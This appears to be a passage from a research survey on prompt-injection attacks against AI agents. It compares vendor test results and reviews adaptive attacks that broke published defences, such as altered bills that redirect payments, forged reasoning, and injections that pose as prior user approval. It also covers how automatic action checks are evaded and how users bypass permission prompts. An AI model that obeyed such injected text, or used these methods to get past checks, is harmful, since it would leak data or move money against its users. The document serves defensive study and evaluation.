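OpenAI's longest series of results comes from a static test, which the company ran on its own models with attacks it already knew. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers models from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July 2026. One set of attacks hides instructions in what the model receives through connectors, which link it to outside services. The other uses stronger attacks aimed at web search and calls to other software. The maximum score is 1, and higher is better.

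| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

All five models faced the same kinds of attack, so the improvement within each column is real, but it covers only attacks that OpenAI knew about and could prepare for. OpenAI does not say how many attacks it used or how many attempts it allowed for each.

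On 3 August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a language model that makes up its own attacks. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for finding text that made other models break their instructions. Sol had a perfect score against the known connector attacks, but according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against it in 3.77% of attempts, and against the cheaper models Terra and Luna in 3.32% and 2.94%.

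One of GPT-Red's techniques, a forged chain of thought, resembles the forged notes that Ye and colleagues used. This technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

Test results can depend as much on the attacker as on the model. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in a set of indirect injection scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, so testing with people alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly safe.

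OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the newest figures in this series. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol, so the attacks' success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also retired the two older tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

Some of Astra's gain may come from familiarity with the attacks, since OpenAI trained it against automated attackers of the same family as those used in the test. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose prompts it had kept out of training. It doesn't mention doing the same for its injection tests.

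Sol did worse on another test in the same card, in which OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a computer that also held a simulated message board. Posts on the board urged the agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out this behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't indicate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can resist 96% of one attacker's attempts and still fail about half the time in a different kind of situation.

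### Anthropic's models in code, on screens and in browsers

Anthropic tests its models separately in different settings and puts more weight on adaptive attacks. In November 2025, it published results from tests in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts at each browser environment. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. Improving the safeguards made a bigger difference, cutting the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 7.6% with Anthropic's old safeguards to 1.4% with the new ones.

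In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with separate attack success rates for coding and for computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that attacks in the coding test never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

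Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, has the most detailed comparison. For coding and computer use, the company used Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. For browsers, it used attacks by professional testers in environments the models had never seen in training. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models wrote working notes before acting and had no extra safeguards. The brackets show the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

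| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.45% (8) | 0.31% (7) | 0.56% (13) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.82% (4) | 2.25% (4) | 0.54% (1) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 29.7% (71) | 0.93% (9) | 3.70% (11) |

Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, so within two months the attack success rate against the Opus line fell by a factor of about 13 in coding and computer use, and of more than eight in browsers. The coding figure may exaggerate the gain. Shade developed its coding attacks against earlier models, which Anthropic doesn't name, before trying them on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, the attacks were fitted to it and not to Opus 5.

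These figures are not comparable with the older ones. Opus 4.5 failed 8.0% of the time in the 2025 browser test, and Opus 4.8 failed 31.5% of the time in the later one. In coding, the failure rate rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8. The increases are more likely due to better attackers than to Claude becoming much easier to attack. Anthropic writes that its models have saturated most public tests, and it has been replacing old tests with harder ones.

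VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives earlier browser results from the May system card. They appear to come from the same test, since it also used 129 environments and had the same result for Opus 4.8. The failure rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 3.70% for Opus 5, the clearest improvement in Anthropic's own data.

Progress was not steady, however. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic hadn't put on general sale, failed 5.9% of the time in the browser test, while its successor, Mythos 5, failed 29.7%. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its resistance to attacks on agents "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. That phrase obscures the browser results, in which Opus 4.8 was much weaker than Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 was close to Opus 4.8.

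Successful attacks were also concentrated in a few situations, which the averages don't show. In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was 7.5%. In browsers, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded (3.70%), in only 11 environments. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about 40. Opus 5 is close to immune in most of these situations and quite weak in a few, so an attacker who can find the weak ones succeeds far more often than average.

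With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and one in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, the success rate fell from 29.7% to zero without any change to the model. Auto mode combines probes, which check incoming text for injected instructions, with the automatic check on outgoing actions. Anthropic describes attackers who refined their texts against the model, but doesn't say whether they also did so against auto mode.

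Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life in one respect. Its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a company's private agent, but less so for a standard product that anyone can buy and practise on.

### The same attacks on several companies' models

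Gray Swan also supplies tests that cover several companies' models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier one, in which a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates of up to 92%. At the end of 2025, a persistent attacker with strong attacks could still expect to beat the best model in this comparison.

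A newer test comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several AI companies. Contestants looked for attacks that would make an agent do irreversible harm, such as stealing data or moving money. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used 28 scenarios and 1,130 of the attacks, which were chosen because they worked on many models. The list was fixed before Opus 5 was tested, so the test was static for that model.

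Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The best result for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, barely lower than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference didn't favour Claude. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's result with the others because contestants had used that model as a target when they devised the attacks.

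Models rank differently depending on the test. Terra and Luna did slightly better than Sol against GPT-Red, but much worse on this test, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

OpenAI tested Astra on a larger set of 1,810 attacks from the same source. The success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's version of the test, so the two versions differ in difficulty or in how the companies ran them. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore weak evidence of which model is safer, although each company's comparison with its own previous model holds.

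### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 an outside company, Trajectory Labs, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents under the same conditions. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic, and ran each ten times per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

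Both companies' agents can run with or without an automatic check on their actions. This check is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent and model | Success rate with the automatic check | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% (none of 720 attempts on each model) | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

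An average of 0.09% over three models and 2,160 attempts is about two successful attacks. Nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, which left too few attacks for auto mode to stop to measure how much it helps. In Codex, far more attacks would have worked without the check, which stopped about two thirds of them. Evidence that auto mode helps has to come from cases where the model is weak, such as Mythos 5 in the browser test.

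Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that isn't among those reported. Such attacks should carry over to other Claude models at least as well as to GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic arranged a test its models would win. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models on weaknesses it found in Opus 4.7, and they could then resist similar attacks without having seen these scenarios. The attackers didn't revise their attacks against the new models or auto mode, so this was not an adaptive test of either.

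Anthropic discloses other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same simple browser connection and left out the companies' own browser extensions, which have built-in safeguards. The results therefore reflect the models more than the complete products, and the gap between the companies could be smaller or larger for people who use the extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

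The gap in the test without checks is hard to explain by chance. A rate of 19.03% is 137 successes in 720 runs. Each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, so the successes must have come from at least 14 scenarios.

Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said at a conference that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. A test that a vendor pays outsiders to run is better than one it runs itself, but the vendor still chooses whether to publish the results.

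### What a result of zero can rule out

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. To find the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with no successes in n independent attempts, set the chance that all of them fail, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 720 attempts with no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, p, is about 0.4%. If attacks of this kind succeeded more often than that, zero successes in 720 attempts would occur less than one time in twenty. For large n, the bound is close to 3 divided by n.

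But the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and repeated runs of the same attack on the same model aren't independent. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, and if it always responded the same way, nine of the ten runs would add no evidence. If the scenarios are the independent units, the sample size is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. Testing three Claude models adds little evidence, because all three were tested on the same scenarios and probably had similar training.

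The right bound lies somewhere between 0.4% and 4%, and the uneven results for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own tests suggest that it is nearer to 4%. Both figures assume that future attacks resemble the 72 in the test, so neither covers other kinds of attack. For example, if every scenario hides a written instruction, failed attacks in the test can't put a bound on the success rate of an attack that works without one, however many there are.

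### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The 6,000 failed emails mentioned earlier, sent to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, outnumber Trajectory Labs' attempts on any one model. According to Willison, Fernando Irarrázaval set up the assistant with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, and about 2,000 people took part in his challenge.

The earlier calculation treated these attempts as independent, but every participant attacked the same assistant, which had one set of instructions. Participants averaged three attempts each, so they had little chance to learn from failure. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.1 also suggest that human attackers can miss many weaknesses.

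Irarrázaval had also given the assistant standing instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of anything in an email. An assistant in daily use can't always follow such strict rules.

Opus 4.6 did much worse in Anthropic's computer-use test, where a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The challenge is therefore evidence of how the model handles plain email with strict instructions and casual attackers, but very little evidence of how it performs in general. The result is still meaningful, because attacks in early 2023 often worked on the first try, while thousands of attempts by motivated people failed here.

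The challenge also partly supports Anthropic's point about detection. Google suspended an account because of the volume of incoming mail, and running the model cost $500. An attacker who sent one victim thousands of emails would also risk detection.

### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

Later in August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). On 30 August, Willison added a correction, suggested by a reader, that this isn't a classic prompt injection because the model never follows malicious instructions from the attacker's website. Willison calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the attacker prepares an environment that turns the agent's own work into something harmful.

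The 80% rate appears to contradict the result of none in 720, and a small sample can't explain the difference. Even if the 80% came from only five runs, four of them successful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to over 99%.

The results are compatible because they concern different failures. In the earlier formula, *e* × *c* × *a*, Trajectory Labs mainly measured *c*, the chance that a model complies with hostile text once it has read it. That chance was very low for the newest Claude models. Rehberger's attack doesn't need the model to comply, so even a model that never complied with hostile text could be exposed to it.

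The attackers also worked differently. Trajectory Labs finished developing its attacks on an older model before trying them on the new ones. Rehberger looked for a weakness in the current product and published an attack that worked. His 80% is the success rate of that one attack, while the figure of zero is an average over 72 scenarios. If Trajectory Labs had added his attack as a 73rd scenario and eight of its ten runs had succeeded, the overall rate would have been only about 1%. The average can therefore be very low even when one attack usually works, and an attacker who knows of that attack has no reason to use the others.

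Willison had expected something like this. In his post of 8 August, he described a project whose setup notes tell the agent to run a third-party component that steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop that, since running third-party components is an ordinary part of programming.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected that the computer had been compromised and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode's automatic check, which had let the program start, blocked the command. Rehberger concludes, and Willison agrees, that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict and monitor their connections, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

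## Adaptive attacks on published defences

Rehberger broke auto mode by studying one product until he found an attack that worked. Other researchers have used the same approach more systematically against defences that a developer can add to an existing model. Their inventors had mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of attacks and reported that almost none succeeded.

### Defences that developers add to a model

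The last column of the table uses the earlier formula, *e* × *c* × *a* (exposure to hostile text, compliance, and the action going through).

| Defence | How it works | Examples | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | Marks untrusted text as data, or repeats the user's request after it | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | *c* |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of attacks so that it ignores them | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | *c* |
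| Injection detector | A separate model checks incoming text and removes or blocks apparent attacks | PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | *e* |
| Output filter | Program code searches each reply for forbidden content before releasing it | A search for a known password | *a* |
| Rules on tool calls | Software checks each call against what the task permits | Progent, CaMeL | *a* |

Warning prompts, fine-tuning and detectors depend on how a model interprets the text. Output filters and rules on tool calls can run as ordinary code, although some rule systems use a language model to write or update the rules. Any of these defences can also interfere with legitimate tasks. For example, a detector may delete harmless text that the agent needs. A useful test therefore measures completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

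### Propose, observe, revise

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses the results to write the next ones. Suppose a detector blocks a text that orders an agent to send an email. The attacker's next version presents the email as a routine part of the user's task. If the detector lets this through but the model ignores it, the attacker still presents the email as part of the task but changes the reason for sending it. Each attempt is a query, and the attacker's budget is the number of queries he can make.

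A person or a program can run this loop. In the team's automated search, one language model wrote eight new texts at a time and another rated the results from 1 to 10. The ratings let the program improve its attacks before the first success, which a plain record of success or failure would not. The search stopped after 800 queries per scenario. In another version, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model itself on its results.

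Researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls attackers "defense-adaptive" if they know how the defence works and "iterative-adaptive" if they refine their attacks through repeated queries. An attacker can have either ability without the other, so some of the later results are hard to compare.

### Twelve defences broken in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

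The table shows some results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
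| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The adaptive search broke GPT-5 Mini without any defence in three quarters of the scenarios, although the fixed attack alone had made the model look immune. The search also needed few queries. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

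PIGuard held up better than the other detectors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

Fine-tuning did no better against adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tested, often by imitating the application developer's instructions. Nasr and colleagues think such training mostly teaches a model to resist the attacks in its training data. Researchers had found the same years earlier with image-recognition models, which became robust only when their developers generated new attacks throughout training.

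Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker, as attacks on MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must come from the text it has read, not the user's request, so MELON reports an attack. A search for attacks that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it wrote texts that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

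### What the human attackers achieved

The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. There were 40 challenges, each combining an AgentDojo task with a model and sometimes a defence. After each attempt, contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls and try again, but they were not told whether a defence was running. According to the paper, contestants beat every challenge.

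At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

In the MELON challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% against the same model without a defence. MELON therefore seems to have made the attack much harder, although someone eventually succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). Contestants' skill and effort varied between challenges, so this doesn't prove that PromptGuard made the model more vulnerable.

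These defences may still be useful, depending on what a developer wants from them. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They say a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware isn't secure, but they accept that detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. A detector can therefore be worth having, as long as nobody gives the agent more access because of it.

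### AutoDojo: ten defences and a weaker attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its automated attacker much less help. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running and sees only how many times each text has succeeded. It has six rounds to revise an attack, and each new text must work on several user requests that lead the agent to the same document. In *PIPETTE*'s terms, this attacker is iterative-adaptive and knows only in general what kinds of defence exist.

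The researchers tested ten defences on five models. They ran 389 attack cases from AgentDojo on each combination. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, which was the weakest of the five models when undefended.

| Defence | Class | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warning prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
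| Spotlighting | Warning prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detector or filter on input | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector or filter on input | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detector or filter on input | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Detector or filter on input | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System-level | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
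| ROPE | System-level | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack because its rules require a newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the more accurate guide to the risk.

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones through. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. In the fixed version, the attacker adds a block of commands, which PIGuard deletes. In the adaptive version, the attacker adds a small fee and a notice that the account for payment has changed. PIGuard detects nothing that looks like a command, so the assistant pays the attacker. The altered bill contains only the kind of information that real bills contain, and a detector strict enough to remove that information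 would make the assistant useless for paying bills.

This also explains why attacks worked better when users left more to the agent. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The 54.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases built on four user tasks, but the pattern was the same with ProtectAI and DataFilter.

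Increasing the number of rounds from two to twelve raised the attacker's success rate against PIGuard only slightly, from 26.0% to 30.8%. The rate fell to 23.4% when the attacker could see the detector's scores and the reason for each failure. With this feedback, the attacking model focused on getting past PIGuard, and its texts became less effective at steering the agent.

The system-level defences, which limit what the agent may do, did best. No attack on GPT-4o-mini got past CaMeL, but with it the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks. ROPE blocks a call when a sensitive value, such as an account number, comes from untrusted content. It stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and preserved most of the agent's usefulness. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and AutoDojo succeeded against it more than twice as often as the fixed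 attack did. This suggests that a rule-based defence remains exposed wherever it uses a model to judge untrusted text.

Progent appears to reduce task completion little in the table, but the researchers also used AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent. ROPE's good results need independent confirmation because its inventors include several of the people who built AutoDojo. Some of them had also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, and they still reported those defences' weaknesses.

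### Guarding a known secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a simple control. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The researchers put three secrets, including a login token and a database identifier, into the standing instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They switched off the model's safety filters and had a second copy of Gemini try to extract the secrets by talking to the chatbot. This was direct injection, so the attacker could read every reply.

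The attacker sent ten messages per round, reworked the best ones and tried different approaches when it got stuck. The researchers compared nine configurations over more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for fragments of the instructions.

In the first 25 rounds, no attack extracted all three secrets from any system protected by a single defence. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds, stopping when a reply scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets. The table shows when replies reached that score.

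| Defence | Round in which it broke | Messages sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of input by fixed patterns and a language model | 39 | 390 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 rounds | 5,000 |

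Leak scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped, so a short test would have missed the increase. When the prompt had security rules at both ends, the worst leak scored 0.05 in 25 rounds and 0.95 in 277 rounds.

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, which matches three runs of 5,000 on the filter alone. The researchers ran another 15,000 on all the defences combined, also without a leak, so the full count should be 30,000.

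The result of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring program detects leaks in much the same way as the filter, which looks for exact matches with the protected text. If the filter works as written, the scoring program will hardly ever find a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring program miss replies that spell out a password letter by letter or put it in code. The experiment therefore shows that no wording can stop a filter from blocking an exact copy of a secret, but not that an attacker couldn't extract the secret in another form.

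The paper's conclusion about defences that rely on the model is also slightly too harsh. With all the defences except the output filter combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but none scored above 0.10. One complete secret scores 0.3, so these leaks contained only fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name.

Even with these reservations, a known secret is about the easiest thing to guard. The developer knows its exact characters, and no proper reply needs to contain them, so the filter can block every copy without harming honest users. Better still, as Deep and colleagues advise, the developer can keep the secret in a separate service and never show it to the model.

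No such list of forbidden strings exists for an agent's actions. In AutoDojo's banking example, the payment to the attacker uses the same tool and format as a payment to the electricity company. The program could distinguish the two only if the user had specified the account, which the user never did. Private data is hard to guard for a similar reason. An assistant may need to give the user's address to a shop, so a filter that blocked the address everywhere to prevent theft would also break the shopping task.

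### An adaptive test of Progent

Rules on tool calls address this problem by checking the action itself. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that confidence in these rules rests on the same kind of evidence that made detectors look strong. They point out that developers mostly report results on AgentDojo and similar benchmarks, whose attacks are older than the defences. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents.

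The abstract by Ma and colleagues overstates the problem by saying that every such system has faced only static tests. Their paper later explains that Progent's developers had run adaptive attacks on their own system and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%. The field lacked independent testing with a common method. Developers' own tests aren't enough, and Ma and colleagues point to a precedent in image recognition, where a 2020 study broke 13 defences that had already undergone adaptive evaluation.

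Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules. The model can also loosen the rules during a task after reading the results of earlier calls, so text that an attacker plants in those results could influence the rules. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presents the harmful action as a necessary step already approved by the user, hoping the model would change the rules to allow it.

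The agent and the rule-writing model both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experiment used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and was repeated three times.

| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

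Progent cut the success of the standard attack to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded no more often. Progent also made the agent less useful and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. The researchers knew the defence but used one handwritten attack template and didn't revise it when it failed. They suspect that its reassuring tone, meant for the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. The researchers say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

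AutoDojo tests the opposite combination, with many revisions but no specific knowledge of Progent. Its 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini is also a lower bound, because the researchers developed the attacks against Progent rules written by a cheaper model, then ran the final test with rules written by GPT-4o. Neither study tested these systems against an attacker who both knew the specific defence and could revise the attack many times. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks can't change the plan in those systems and so would fail in most of the study's scenarios. They suggest using tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, which would be a harder and more informative test.

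Rules on tool calls should hold up better than detectors. An attacker needs only a new phrasing to beat a detector, but under a correct rule he has to achieve his aim through calls that the rule allows. Some rules allow a lot, however, and Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's inventors have demonstrated two indirect ways of leaking data from it.

### How far the results apply to current products

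The choice of model affected AutoDojo's results at least as much as the choice of defence. Its 28.0% success rate against PIGuard was the highest of five results. The others were 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without any defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% on the newer GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Haiku 4.5. Replacing an old model with a resistant one therefore protected the agent better than most of the added defences did, and avoided the lost tasks they caused.

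A model with a low attack success rate against AutoDojo may still fail against a more patient attacker. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but not when Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. When Deep and colleagues tested models with no added defence, GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

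A real attacker may never learn whether an agent followed the injected instructions, unless he can test the attack on his own account with the same product. Testing on an open model is a poor substitute. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which attacks did not transfer easily between open models and leading commercial ones. Products also combine several defences, while these studies mostly tested them one at a time. However, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got through combinations of detectors.

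The tasks are simulated, and AgentDojo's tools are simpler than a real mailbox or company network. The results could be too high or too low, because a real system gives an attacker more places to hide text but may also have controls that the simulation lacks.

Some researchers now test new defences more severely. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a description of the defence and 200 attempts per case, so it combines both kinds of adaptation. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares seven defences, including Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL, against attacks that tamper with the user's task. None of the studies by Nasr, Ma, Deep, Narisetty and their colleagues tested the newest commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

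## Approval of an agent's actions, by people and by automatic checks

An injected instruction does no harm until the agent acts on it. For years, coding agents' main default safeguard at that point was the permission prompt, which shows the user the next action to approve or reject. A user who reads every prompt can stop an attacker's command, as well as mistakes that involve no attacker, such as deleting the wrong files. Most of the evidence that people rarely read so carefully comes from Anthropic, which has since replaced most prompts with an automatic check.

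### What users do with permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each file change and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which can't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received. Anthropic provides a more informative comparison: users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks. People do seem to review when the question is worth the effort, though a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, not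 because she has spotted a danger.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have bypassed them at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow every command that starts Python or another programming language. Such commands can do almost anything the user can, so allowing them all is close to having no prompts at all. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same kind of rule for Python.

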